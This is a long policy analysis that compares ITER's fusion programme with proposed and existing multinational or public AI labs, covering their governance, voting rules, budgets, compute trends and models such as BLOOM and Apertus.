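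ITER membership gave China, among other things, practice in making fusion components. ASIPP, the institute in Hefei that leads BEST's design, made one of ITER's large ring-shaped magnets, its smaller correction coils and the feeders that bring current and coolant to the magnets. The Southwestern Institute of Physics in Chengdu also supplies components. Members insisted on contributing components rather than just money partly to get this kind of training. The arrangement slowed ITER, but it also prepared China's rival programme.

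China also gained access to ITER's design. Under the ITER Agreement, each member can use all the intellectual property the project generates and share it with others at home, as ITER explained in 2024. China pays about 9% of the construction cost and can use the results of the work that other members fund. The main exception is technology that manufacturers or members owned before they brought it to the project.

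Richard Pitts, an ITER physicist who has watched BEST being built, told the *New York Times* that China learned a great deal from ITER and is now using that knowledge to make its own advances, according to the reprint in the Deccan Herald. Pitts is a good witness because he works for ITER and has seen the site where China is using the knowledge. But he gave no example of a part of BEST that came from ITER's design, and as an ITER employee he has some interest in the project being seen as influential.

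China learned from American and French researchers as well as from ITER. In 2011 American scientists led the installation of plasma-control and wall-preparation systems on EAST, using techniques they had developed over the previous decade. The Department of Energy credited this work with helping EAST quickly reach steady high-confinement plasmas. French researchers helped China with another tokamak.

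China's programme now helps ITER too. In January 2024, ITER's scientists ran more than 400 pulses in nine days on EAST, a Chinese tokamak, to test how reliably a tokamak can operate with tungsten walls (Pitts, 2024, in *A wealth of data harvested*). Months later, ITER's managers proposed tungsten for their own machine. Alain Bécoulet, ITER's chief scientist, said China is "not simply copying or redoing."

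Access to ITER can't fully explain China's speed, since the six other members have the same rights and none of their governments is due to start a comparable D–T tokamak this decade. China could apply what it learned from ITER because it was also paying for factories, test halls and a machine of its own.

### ITER opens its files

Until recently, private companies had no regular way to access ITER's knowledge. In November 2023, the ITER Council asked the project to engage with them. In May 2024, about 350 people, including representatives of more than 30 start-ups, attended a workshop at the ITER site.

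The companies mainly asked for a list of ITER's documents and an official channel for requesting them. David Kingham of Tokamak Energy said that it had been "challenging to get a hold of information from ITER" and that the company had relied on personal contacts. According to ITER's *Different approaches around the world*, Creely, by then in charge of tokamak operations at CFS, wanted existing documents straight away instead of a handbook that was still years off. Companies also asked for staff exchanges, the names of proven suppliers, and help with magnets, heating, breeding blankets and regulators. They wanted to know what had failed so that they wouldn't pay to repeat the same tests. But Science|Business reported that some in the private sector doubted there was much to learn.

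ITER launched a formal programme on 1 November 2024. ITER's *Private Sector Fusion Engagement Project* lists what it had done by 2026:

- It had shared more than 10,000 documents, out of an archive of over a million.
- It had made two of its main simulation tools open source.
- It had signed a cooperation agreement with TAE, mainly on the beams that heat a plasma.
- It had opened its international groups of tokamak experts to company staff. CFS and the Chinese company ENN had completed the formalities.

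Access is still slow. A company must be based in a member country, and staff check each document for export-controlled material and other people's intellectual property. Bécoulet told Fusion Energy Insights' *3 Key Insights* (2026) that a member should nominate the company and that ITER likes to keep the domestic agencies "in the loop". Companies based only in the United Kingdom, which is no longer a member, cannot get everything.

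The programme came too late to help CFS design SPARC. CFS published the design in 2020 and tested its model coil in 2021, three years before ITER began sharing documents with companies in earnest. Those documents might save CFS time on ARC, where breeding blankets and licensing matter more than they do for SPARC.

### Whether they are competitors

In 2024, ITER publicly maintained that public and private fusion projects complement each other. A week before ITER's first private sector workshop, its head of communication, Laban Coblentz (2024), questioned whether the two were really in a race in *ITER hosting private sector workshop*. A month earlier, ITER's *Increased awareness in a changing landscape* had described their cultures as "not by any means opposed or contradictory".

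The project has an interest in this view, because an institution that exists to help everyone can't be overtaken. Fusion Energy Insights reports that the workshops arose from a need to show that ITER was still valuable after its delays. The member governments were then considering a plan that delayed D–T operation to 2039, and they wanted results from their money sooner.

The claim that ITER does not compete with other fusion projects is fair for electricity. *ITER and the Fusion Ecosystem* (2026), a fact sheet from the American project office, US ITER, says that ITER is not a model for a pilot plant. The claim is weaker for the first burning plasma in a tokamak, which was ITER's central purpose and which SPARC may produce a decade earlier. Public and private projects also compete for scarce engineers, and C-Mod's staff would probably say that ITER competed with them for money.

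Pietro Barabaschi, ITER's director-general, has since become franker. In ITER's *Pietro Barabaschi has a message* (2026), he welcomes competition, saying it is "not good to be the only game in town", and admits that "too much deference to collaboration slowed execution" at times. This admission deserves more weight than the statements about harmony because it counts against his own organisation.

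### Could the money have done more elsewhere?

Critics of ITER can accept that SPARC and China's programme drew on ITER and public research, and still object that the same money would have bought faster progress in another machine. American physicists designed three plausible alternatives, the compact copper tokamaks CIT, BPX and FIRE, with radii of 2.1 to 2.6 metres and a predicted Q of 5 or more. Creely and colleagues think these machines would probably have reached breakeven. Copper magnets don't suit a power plant, but the machines could have produced a burning plasma decades before 2039. Creely and colleagues are building a machine of the same type, so their judgement is hardly neutral, but it rests on the methods that ITER's designers used.

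Without ITER, governments might not have spent the money on fusion at all. In 2016 the US Senate's appropriators wanted to stop paying for ITER. They proposed cutting the fusion budget from $438 million to $280 million and moving the money to other energy programmes, according to MIT News. C-Mod would have gained nothing. ITER did still take money from other fusion research in the United States, because the US contribution came out of a nearly fixed budget. In China, ITER may have increased funding for other fusion research, because membership gave scientists an argument for more spending at home.

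### Being first and being slow

Rivals could learn from ITER without waiting for it to run. Coblentz told Fusion Energy Insights that his colleagues had once expected to build the machine first and transfer the knowledge afterwards, but that it "emerged in a much different way". ITER's defenders can fairly say that the unfinished machine has already been useful, but this does little to excuse its delays. The *ITER Physics Basis* appeared in 1999, seven years before the members signed their treaty and long before ITER missed a date, so SPARC's designers would have benefited just as much from ITER's early work if construction had gone to plan.

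ITER's members will have taken far longer to start research than CFS expects to take with SPARC. The reasons include work ITER had to do because it came first, the difficulty of building a much larger machine, and delays that better management could have avoided. Comparing ITER with a later project doesn't show how much each of these contributed. It is fairer to compare ITER with other first-of-a-kind machines, such as Wendelstein 7-X and the National Ignition Facility, which also took about twice as long as planned.

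A late start does not fully explain the rivals' speed either. CFS and MIT developed their new magnet almost on schedule, although nobody had built one like it before. If CFS were fast only because it borrowed knowledge, the magnet should have been the slow part.

Others have since followed CFS. Energy Singularity, the Shanghai start-up, matched CFS's magnet in much less time, after CFS had shown that such a coil would work. Few people would conclude that CFS had managed its magnet programme badly. By the same reasoning, the speed of SPARC and BEST is weak evidence of how well ITER was run. ITER's missed deadlines are better evidence, because its own managers set them, knowing that they were building the first machine of its kind.

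## Multinational and public AI labs: proposals and projects so far

No group of governments has yet built an AI laboratory close to ITER's scale. Researchers have been drawing up plans for one since at least 2023, and on 2 December 2026 seven European countries announced a much smaller version. The plans differ widely in membership, funding and purpose, so ITER is a better guide to some than to others.

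Most of the plans concern large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Developers train such a model by adjusting billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, until it predicts text well. This keeps hundreds or thousands of specialised chips (GPUs) busy for weeks or months. For the usual designs, the number of arithmetic operations is roughly

$$C \approx 6ND,$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters the model uses at each step and $D$ is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training text. Several proposals would set legal limits on the number of operations. A frontier model is one at or near the highest general ability that anyone has reached.

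### Four kinds of laboratory

The proposals differ most in what would happen to the companies that lead the field today.

- A joint frontier lab would combine the leading companies and several governments in one project. Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, proposes a growing coalition that would first secure its chips and data centres, then work out how to keep very capable AI safe, and only then build it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) includes a partnership between companies and allied governments, led by the United States.
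- A catch-up lab would leave the leaders out and try to match them. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, has designed one for Europe.
- An exclusive lab would be the only place allowed to build the most advanced AI, under a treaty that bound everyone else. The best-known example is the Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC).
- A safety lab would study the risks of AI systems and publish tests and tools, without trying to build the most capable system itself.

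Writers have used the phrase "CERN for AI" for at least three of these. Brundage, who used to head policy research at OpenAI, means a joint frontier lab. The Centre for Future Generations means a catch-up lab. Chatham House, the British foreign-policy institute, mainly discusses a safety lab. The European Commission used the phrase in another sense in February 2025, when it described a plan for large shared data centres as "akin to a CERN for AI", although a data centre hosts other people's projects and has no research programme of its own.

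CERN itself, the particle-physics laboratory near Geneva, is a poor match for most of these proposals, because no company is competing with it to find new particles and it doesn't sell its results. More than twenty member states pay for accelerators that none of them could easily afford alone. According to Chatham House, each state has one vote on the council, which decides by simple majority. Brundage is unsure whether to keep using the term "CERN for AI", because it leaves open who would join, who would decide, and whether existing companies would carry on alongside the project.

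A safety lab could be useful even if it never had the best model. But Chatham House points out that it would need to examine the companies' newest systems and training data, which the companies have so far opened to outsiders only by voluntary agreement. The lab would learn about new capabilities late, which might also make it harder to recruit good researchers.

### Intelsat, a joint project that moved quickly

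*Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, proposes a different precedent, Intelsat, which built the first global network of communications satellites. The paper defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches the most capable people at essentially all economically relevant mental work.

In 1961 the United States was ahead of the Soviet Union in communications satellites but behind in human spaceflight, and President Kennedy wanted a quick success. The telephone company AT&T was planning a satellite system, mainly for the profitable routes between rich countries. The government preferred one that would also serve developing countries and earn their goodwill. In 1962 Congress set up a private company, COMSAT, to build the system with other countries. European governments, Canada, Japan and Australia signed an interim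 agreement with the United States in August 1964.

Members invested money, paid for the satellite time they used and received a return on their investment. Their votes depended on their expected use of the system. This gave the United States 60.1% of the votes at the start and guaranteed it at least 50.5% after that. But fourteen kinds of important decision also needed the votes of other members holding at least 12.5%, so the United States could not make them without the support of at least one European country.

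The agreement also kept deadlocks from lasting. If members had not agreed after 60 days on some of those decisions, including budgets, contracts and launches, the extra votes required fell to 8.5%, exactly the share that Canada, Australia and Japan held together. The Europeans could therefore delay a budget by two months but couldn't block it permanently. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously. ITER's council also preferred unanimity, but Intelsat's members knew that holding out would gain them little.

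COMSAT managed the system for its first 15 years and bought the satellites through competitive bidding. A member's companies could expect contracts in proportion to its investment, but only if their price and quality were competitive. ITER had no such condition because its members had divided up the components among themselves in advance.

Intelsat launched its first satellite in April 1965, eight months after the members signed, and covered every inhabited continent by 1969. The Soviet Union set up a rival network only in 1971, and it stayed small. Forethought concludes that several governments can build a commercially and strategically important technology together and meet their goals.

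That conclusion is sound, but Intelsat had advantages that few AI labs would share. COMSAT had ordered the first satellite before the other countries signed. The United States had the technology and money to build the system alone, and it controlled the rockets. European governments considered threatening to build a rival, then realised they couldn't build one. Intelsat therefore shows that partners need not slow down a country that is already ahead. It is much weaker evidence on whether countries that are behind could catch up by pooling their efforts.

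To get the interim agreement signed within two years, the United States had to promise to negotiate a permanent one later. Those talks began in 1969, and the permanent agreement took effect only in 1973. It capped the American vote at 40% and phased out COMSAT's management role over the following six years. Regional satellites and undersea fibre-optic cables later took much of Intelsat's business, and its members privatised it in 2001.

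Forethought acknowledges that AI differs from satellites in important ways. Private companies now own nearly all the chips and expertise, and AI would have more military uses, which would make governments less willing to share it. But the United States depends on its allies more than it did in 1964. TSMC in Taiwan makes the most advanced chips, and ASML in the Netherlands makes the machines that print them.

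### An AGI project with an American majority

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) drafts a treaty based on the Intelsat model. The author calls the draft a work in progress and expects many details to be wrong, but it is one of the few proposals specific enough to check.

The nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and four countries that matter to the chip supply: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Other countries could join later, including China. Taiwan would not be a founder, because its presence would make China less likely to join.

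Members would buy shares and receive a proportional part of the profits. They could contribute goods and services as well as money, and such in-kind payments caused trouble at ITER. The draft would divide the shares as follows:

| Holder | Share of equity | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | yes |
| The eight other founding members together | 15% | yes |
| Countries that agree not to train frontier models themselves | 10% | unclear for non-members |
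| Later members, companies and individuals | 23%, sold in stages | countries only |

A simple majority would settle most questions, so the United States could usually decide alone. Major decisions, such as which company to hire, what goals to give the AI and when to release it, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders.

The strength of the first of these two conditions depends on a detail that the draft leaves open. If members count votes as a share of all the equity, the United States and the other founders together have 67%, barely above two thirds. Until other countries bought shares, almost any founder could then block a major decision. If they count only the founders' shares, the United States has

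$$\frac{52}{52+15} \approx 78\%$$

and meets the two-thirds threshold without help. Only the second condition would then restrain it, since six of the nine founders must agree and any four could refuse. Under the first reading the project could be as easy to block as ITER, and under the second it would be closer to early Intelsat. Unlike Intelsat's agreement, the draft has no rule that lowers the threshold after a deadlock.

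The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to train its models, and would pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times as large as they would otherwise attempt. Companies could also buy non-voting shares. Members would have to ban training runs above 10²⁷ operations unless the project approved them, which makes the proposal both a joint frontier lab and an exclusive lab. Half of the data centres would be in the United States and half in other founding countries.

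Allies would also need protection if the United States tried to take over the project. The draft gives leaders of every founding country a switch that could shut down the data centres. If this proves technically feasible, the project would also encrypt the finished model's weights and give each founder a part, so that nobody could use the model unless two thirds of the founders agreed. Forethought gives American leaders several reasons to accept such limits, including shared costs, foreign researchers and a secure supply of chips. It also admits that the extra bureaucracy could make the project fall behind its competitors.

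### A European lab run by member states

The Centre for Future Generations' plan, *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki et al., 2025), starts from the opposite position, because Europe has none of the leading AI companies. It proposes a lab for AI that people can trust. Its members would be the countries of the European Economic Area, Britain, Switzerland and Canada. Other countries could become partial members with access only to less sensitive work.

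Each member government would appoint one representative to a board, subject to approval by a large majority of the others. Each country's voting weight would depend partly on how much it had invested, and major decisions would need a weighted supermajority. The European Commission might have a seat to break ties. The plan doesn't set the weights or the size of the supermajority, so it isn't yet possible to tell which countries could block a decision.

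Petropoulos and colleagues try to keep the board out of daily work. It would choose the executive director, admit members and approve the largest training runs and releases. The director would hire and dismiss the other managers, who could not add layers of hierarchy without the board's permission. Below them, programme directors would have wide freedom to spend money on research lasting five to seven years. Petropoulos and colleagues take this arrangement from DARPA, the American defence research agency, and ARIA, a British agency modelled on it.

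Companies would advise but not vote. They could pay for particular programmes, rent spare computing time, or license models that the lab considered too sensitive to publish. *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI*, an earlier article by Reddel and Pataki for the same think tank, suggests paying participating countries and companies dividends from the sale of models.

The plan would cost €30–35 billion in its first three years, including about €25 billion for data centres. The total is more than the €25.8 billion Europe expects to spend on its entire share of ITER. Reddel and Pataki estimated that the lab would need about 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 units, each with two GPUs, to compete with the leading companies by 2026. The members would have to keep paying after the first three years, because Petropoulos and colleagues expect the chips to last only about four years.

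Petropoulos and colleagues recommend setting the lab up as a joint undertaking, a type of EU body that can take public and private money and set its own salaries. They rejected a treaty organisation like CERN because it would take too long to create. EuroHPC, the joint undertaking that buys Europe's public supercomputers, was running ten months after the Commission proposed it. But it then struggled to hire specialists and had only 36 staff at the end of 2023.

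Europe's fusion projects show that legal form has little effect on how well a project runs. JET, which started on time, and Fusion for Energy, which consultants found cumbersome in 2013, were both set up as joint undertakings under the Euratom treaty. A new AI lab would need a central team and ready cash, as JET had, whatever its legal status.

### A monopoly by treaty

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a single secure facility with the sole right to develop advanced AI, so it would have no competitors to fall behind. Members would order cloud-computing companies to refuse any outside training run above a suggested limit of 10²⁴ operations, and would control the export of advanced chips. The lab would begin with models no more capable than existing ones, try to prove them safe, and stop if it couldn't. It would share the scientific and economic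 benefits among all members.

Hausenloy and colleagues set no voting rules or budget and deliberately leave aside whether governments would agree. *Taking control* (2023), which also proposes MAGIC, ties it to a worldwide cap on computing. The design depends on that cap because, if a large country stayed outside, MAGIC would have faster competitors, and each pause for safety would put it further behind.

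A cap on operations also becomes easier to evade as developers learn to get more from each operation. Hausenloy and colleagues would therefore lower MAGIC's limit over time. That limit was already strict, at a thousandth of Forethought's, and a Swiss university project has since exceeded it.

### Models that public projects have trained

Publicly funded AI projects so far include BigScience, an international collaboration that produced a model called BLOOM, and OpenEuroLLM, a European consortium that is still at work. Switzerland's Apertus is also publicly funded, but it is a national project.

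| | BLOOM | OpenEuroLLM | Apertus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partners | more than 1,000 researchers from over 70 countries | 20 European universities, companies and computing centres | two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre |
| Budget | French computing grant worth about €3 million, plus time that employers gave | €37.4 million, of which €20.6 million from the EU | about CHF 20 million for the wider Swiss AI Initiative, plus computing time |
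| Computing | 1.1 million GPU-hours; about 4 × 10²³ operations | time on Europe's public supercomputers | about 6 million GPU-hours; about 6 × 10²⁴ operations |
| Launch to release | May 2021 to July 2022 (14 months) | began February 2025; final models due by 2028 | December 2023 to September 2025 (21 months) |
| Distance from the best models of its date | more than two years | too early to judge | nearly three years on one standard exam |

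Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, organised BigScience as a year-long workshop. Volunteers formed groups to collect text, design the model and settle its licence. Their model, BLOOM, had 176 billion parameters and was trained on 366 billion tokens in 46 human languages and 13 programming languages. The final training run took 117 days on 384 GPUs in Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer.

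BLOOM was about the size of OpenAI's GPT-3, which had appeared in May 2020, and took slightly more computing to train, but it was weaker in English. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects on which guessing earns 25%, BLOOM scored between 30% and 39%, depending on how testers set the questions. GPT-3 scored 44%. Google's PaLM, published three months before BLOOM, scored 69% and used about six times as much computing as BLOOM to train. Only about a third of BLOOM's training text was in English, so the exam understates its abilities, but it was still far behind the best models of the time.

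Apertus came from ETH Zurich, its sister university EPFL in Lausanne, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. The larger of its two versions has 70 billion parameters and learned from 15 trillion tokens, so by the formula above its training took

$$6 \times (70 \times 10^{9}) \times (15 \times 10^{12}) \approx 6 \times 10^{24}$$

operations, six times MAGIC's proposed limit. The developers published the training data and methods as well as the model. They used only publicly available text and removed material from websites that had asked AI companies not to collect it.

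In the developers' own tests of general knowledge, the untuned version of Apertus scored about the same as Llama 3.1 70B, an open model that Meta had released 14 months earlier after a similar amount of training. The version tuned to follow instructions scored about 70% on MMLU, the same as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 from 2022, while GPT-4 had scored 86% in March 2023. Apertus was therefore further behind the best companies at its release than BLOOM had been, although it used about sixteen times as much computing.

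OpenEuroLLM has the broadest formal partnership of the three. Charles University in Prague coordinates it, and the partners want to build open models for all the EU's official languages and several others. They planned to release first versions in mid-2026 and final ones by the project's end in early 2028. Shared equally, the budget would give each partner less than €2 million over three years, little more than a small research group costs. The project has no final model to compare with those of its competitors, so it isn't yet evidence of whether a large formal consortium is slower.

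### Many partners or too little money

All three projects had far fewer resources than the companies they are compared with, so their results don't show how much partnership itself held them back. A fairer test is to compare each model with one of similar size trained by a single organisation.

Meta's OPT-175B, released in May 2022, is a close match for BLOOM. Both were open attempts to reproduce GPT-3, with almost the same number of parameters and similar amounts of computing on the same type of chip. OPT did somewhat better in English, while BLOOM covered many more languages. BLOOM was not clearly worse than this model from one well-organised company, which suggests that having a thousand collaborators did not badly hamper the work.

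The number of chips also explains much of the time BLOOM took. Meta trained OPT on 992 GPUs. With as many, and the same efficiency, BLOOM's final run would have taken

$$117 \times \frac{384}{992} \approx 45 \text{ days}$$

instead of 117. Nor was the national project faster. Apertus took seven months longer than BLOOM with far fewer partners, although its training run was much larger and its supercomputer was still being completed when the work began.

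Spending on the final training run can't fully explain the gap either. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, which uses 37 billion parameters at each step and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. That comes to about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly half of what Apertus used nine months later, yet V3 scored 88% on MMLU. Partnership is unlikely to explain the gap, since Apertus had few partners, all in one country. DeepSeek had a more efficient design, fewer restrictions on its data, and a full-time team that had already trained several models. Its published computing figure also leaves out the experiments that led to V3.

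Small budgets therefore probably limit public projects more in the work before the final training run than in the run itself. A university can get a few million GPU-hours on a public supercomputer for one model, but it has more trouble paying specialists for years while they try ideas that fail. BigScience relied largely on people with other jobs, and many returned to those jobs when the workshop ended.

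BLOOM's researchers came from dozens of countries, but France supplied the computer and one company coordinated the work. No foreign ministry had to approve changes to the model. In that respect BigScience resembled JET more than ITER. BLOOM shows that an international staff can train a large model in about a year, but it doesn't show how several governments would behave if each owned part of the project, which is the arrangement that slowed ITER.

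### What Europe is planning now

The EU's aims have shifted since Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, took up the idea of a CERN for AI in 2024. A year later she described European AI as essential to Europe's independence. *What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means* (Soares and Jahangir, 2026) reports that in September 2026 she told the European Parliament that Europe does not have to develop the frontier technology to gain the most from it. She wanted Europe to "pace the frontier" instead, and announced plans to bring the leading American labs together to discuss the risks of their models.

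Most of the money is going to computers and industrial uses. In July the EU invited bids for seven "gigafactories", very large data centres for training AI (Euronews, *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies*, 2026). In a separate project, 19 member states want to put more than €10 billion into AI for industry (Krempl, *Europe’s billion-euro offensive*, 2026). Neither project would create a laboratory with its own frontier model.

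Some Europeans want a larger effort. *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* (2026) sets a target of 15% of the world's AI computing capacity by 2030, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *A Nobel laureate and a former EU commissioner*. Independent experts wrote the strategy without money from companies, governments or the EU, and its backers include the Nobel-winning economist Philippe Aghion and the former EU commissioner Margrethe Vestager. At the end of November, an EU envoy said Europe had 12 to 18 months to catch up with the United States and China, according to Euronews' *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China* (2026).

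Two days later, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland joined the Commission in launching the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), the nearest thing yet to a multinational AI lab. Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026), the French president's announcement, says EFAI will combine public computing capacity with private investment. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* (2026) reports that the lab will be non-profit and that private partners have committed €800 million over five years. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* puts the initial funding above €1 billion and says work should start in the second quarter of 2027.

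The next day President Macron and the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, announced that eight large European companies would work together on AI projects, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race*. Macron said he was convinced that Europe could win the race, a much bolder claim than von der Leyen's in September.

EFAI is closest to a catch-up lab, but it may not try to copy the leaders' methods. Le Fil IA's *Sept pays européens lancent à Paris l'initiative EFAI* (2026), an automated news summary, says the lab will study new kinds of AI, such as models of the physical world. It also gives the computing capacity as 100 million GPU-hours a year, though this figure is uncertain until the partners confirm it. That would keep about 11,400 GPUs running all year, while Reddel and Pataki's plan called for 400,000.

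EFAI would still be far better equipped than earlier public projects. Its yearly allowance would be more than 90 times what BLOOM's final run took and about 16 times what Apertus used. If the chips were similar to Nvidia's H100 and worked at 40% of their top speed, each would perform about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. Using the whole allowance for one model would give

$$10^{8} \times 3{,}600 \times (4 \times 10^{14}) \approx 1.4 \times 10^{26}$$

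operations, more than 20 times the training of Apertus. A sensible lab would spend much of that on experiments, so its largest model would be smaller.

The budget for people and research looks smaller. EFAI's private commitments average €160 million a year. Excluding data centres, the Centre for Future Generations' lab would have €5–10 billion for its first three years, or ten to twenty times as much per year. EFAI's researchers would also use computers they don't own. Governments are contributing mainly in kind, by providing computing capacity, so EFAI's speed will depend partly on whether its managers can decide how to use those machines or must ask each country for time on them.

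## Which causes of ITER's delay would carry over to an AI lab

Much of ITER's delay came from building a first-of-its-kind machine out of unique parts, and an AI lab would avoid most of that. It would still face disputes over where to put things, whom to hire and who decides. Each lost month would also put it further behind than a lost month put ITER, because its competitors improve much faster than fusion machines do.

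### Parts, designs and permits

ITER's manufacturers had to make components that nobody had made before, and defects in two of them stopped module assembly for nearly two years. An AI lab buys its main component, the chip, ready-made, and technicians can replace a failed chip with an identical one. In *The Moonshot*, Leicht (2026) guesses that a coalition without the United States or China would need about 3 million of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to reach the frontier. The data centres would need five to six gigawatts of power, which is a huge but familiar construction job. Leicht points out that Germany built liquefied gas terminals within ten months during the 2022 energy crisis.

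An American company designs the best chips, and the American government can stop their export, a weakness that ITER's magnets didn't have. Leicht reports that in June 2026 the government used export controls to shut down Fable 5, then the leading AI model. It acted for domestic reasons, but cut off allied countries as a side effect. It might also cut off their supply of chips if they tried to match the American labs. Leicht suggests that the coalition could threaten to withhold the European machines that print advanced chips, but calls this "a highly risky bet".

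ITER's engineers also had to settle their design early. Once members had ordered niobium-tin coils, nobody could switch to a better superconductor. AI researchers can change a model's design and train a new version within months on the same chips. The chips do age, but gradually. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI, finds that older generations of Nvidia chips supply less than half of total installed Nvidia computing power about four years after they are introduced.

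A treaty could still fix choices that engineers would leave open. Governments that had told their parliaments they were funding one new kind of AI might find it hard to switch when another kind worked better. The treaty draft in Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* avoids one such problem by letting the project change the limit on outside training runs as algorithms improve, without renegotiating the treaty.

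Nuclear licensing has no direct equivalent in AI. Even in fusion, the burden depends on the country. Fusion for Energy notes that Britain and the United States regulate fusion outside their rules for fission reactors. An AI lab would need planning permission and grid connections, but so would its competitors.

Security clearance is a closer match. Brundage wants a joint lab to protect its models to the highest of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND before it pools its members' capabilities. Staff would need vetting, and governments that don't normally share intelligence would have to accept one another's checks. Brundage also suggests dividing technical secrets among teams to limit the damage from any one leak or defection, but concedes that this might make it too hard to win outsiders' trust. Dividing secrets would also recreate some of the boundaries that slowed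 ITER's engineers.

### Nationality and consent

Members of a multinational AI lab would not each train separate layers of a model, but they could still divide up the sites, jobs and contracts. Forethought's draft splits the data centres between the United States and the other founders. Leicht expects some treasuries to insist on local data centres, and would spread the lab's offices over several cities. Reddel and Pataki would put their proposed 200,000 processors at no more than five sites.

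Dividing the hardware among sites does moderate harm, mainly to the largest training runs. Chips training one model have to exchange results constantly, which is easier when they are in one place, but separate sites can run separate experiments without much loss.

Dividing the staff could do more harm. CFG, the Brussels think tank that designed the European catch-up lab, argues that the leading companies succeeded by combining large computers with dense clusters of excellent researchers. ITER had to balance nationalities among its managers and ended up with too many managers. The temptation to balance nationalities would be just as strong at an AI lab. Even Leicht, who wants the lab to copy the structure of a private company, would spread its seven or so founders across the participating nationalities.

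A multinational AI lab would need its members' consent for fewer decisions than ITER does. At ITER, moving one pipe could require several governments' agencies to renegotiate contracts, while a researcher at an AI lab could rewrite training code without affecting anyone's factory. Members would still have to agree on budgets, the largest training runs and releases. Brundage warns that a country or company with its own secret project could use its votes to slow the joint lab down while it caught up. One remedy would be to give some decisions to randomly chosen people who have no stake in a competitor. Leicht proposes that each government appoint one senior official, with a capable staff, to deal with the lab and keep other officials out of its technical work.

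### What a three-year wait would cost

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights* (October 2026). Suppose several governments approve a budget that would buy 1% of one quarter's supply, and their lab opens three years later. Three years contain four doublings, so manufacturers would by then be selling

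$$2^{36/9} = 16$$

times as much computing power per quarter. If the lab had bought its chips at the start and stored them, they would equal about 0.06% of a quarter's supply when it switched them on.

The lab would do better to keep the cash and order late. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) covers more than 500 machines, and a summary reprinted by Human Progress reports that each year the performance of the leading ones grew by a factor of 2.5 while their hardware cost doubled. A dollar therefore bought about 25% more computing power each year, or about twice as much after three years. Ordering late would leave the lab with an eighth of its intended share instead of a sixteenth. The rest of the gap comes from other buyers spending more, so the lab could close it only with a bigger budget.

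*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) similarly projects that the cost of the leading computing cluster will rise nearly sevenfold, from $3 billion in 2025 to $20.6 billion in 2028. It relies partly on the same research, so the two estimates aren't independent.

A lab that wanted one of the world's largest data centres would fall behind even faster, because Epoch AI finds that the record for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The table shows the effect of each wait if both trends continued.

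| Wait between budget and operation | Growth in computing power sold per quarter | Growth in the largest single site |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.6 times | 1.8 times |
| 12 months | 2.5 times | 3.3 times |
| 18 months | 4 times | 6 times |
| 36 months | 16 times | 35 times |

The bottom row is the least certain. Epoch AI sees some evidence that growth in chip sales is slowing, though the evidence isn't statistically significant. It puts AI capital spending at close to $1 trillion a year, which can't keep doubling for long. If growth slowed to 1.5 times a year, a three-year wait would put a lab behind by a factor of 3.4 instead of 16.

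Few labs would have to wait three years to begin work, either. EFAI, the new European lab, plans to start next year on public computers. Leicht proposes taking over government supercomputers and renting whatever else is available, so researchers could begin on the first day. The wait applies mainly to a lab that insists on building its own data centres first.

ITER's technology aged much more slowly than AI does. Two decades passed between its final design and CFS's test of a large coil made of a better superconductor. The older magnets made ITER large and expensive, but its goal, a Q of 10, will mean the same in 2039 as it did in 2001. A lab that aims for the AI frontier has a moving goal. If in 2029 it finished exactly the model it had planned in 2026, the model would meet its specification but be behind the frontier.

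### Public money in fusion, private money in AI

Governments still pay for most fusion research. Of the €20.35 billion in funding that Fusion for Energy identified in China, the European Union, Japan, Britain and the United States between 2022 and 2025, about 78% was public. Without the public money for Chinese companies, much of which may only have been pledged, the public share would still be about 73%.

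In AI, private capital leads. Companies' share of the computing power in the supercomputer dataset rose from about 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) puts the largest cloud companies' AI investment at nearly $700 billion this year, around 30 times the fusion investment that Fusion for Energy found over four years. Most of the world's AI computing power probably doesn't go to frontier AI, but the leading labs also spend heavily. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026. OpenAI committed to about $50 billion for the year, according to Epoch AI (2026).

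ITER is slower than CFS but much richer, and it has survived being slow because no private company is trying to build a machine of its size. A multinational AI lab without the leading companies would be both slower and poorer than its competitors. The private money committed to EFAI averages €160 million a year, less than Anthropic has recently spent on computing every two days. EFAI's governments will also supply computing time, but not nearly enough to close the gap.

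Public money might be steadier than private AI spending, which depends on investors' confidence. If investors lost confidence, the companies would have to cut back, and a lab with several years of guaranteed funding could then narrow the gap without speeding up.

### Could a catch-up lab catch up?

Critics of the "CERN for AI" idea argue that a new lab would stay two or three generations of models behind unless everyone else paused, because the leading companies would keep improving their models while it recruited staff and found buildings. They say a lab that far behind would do little for safety, since the most dangerous systems would be somewhere else.

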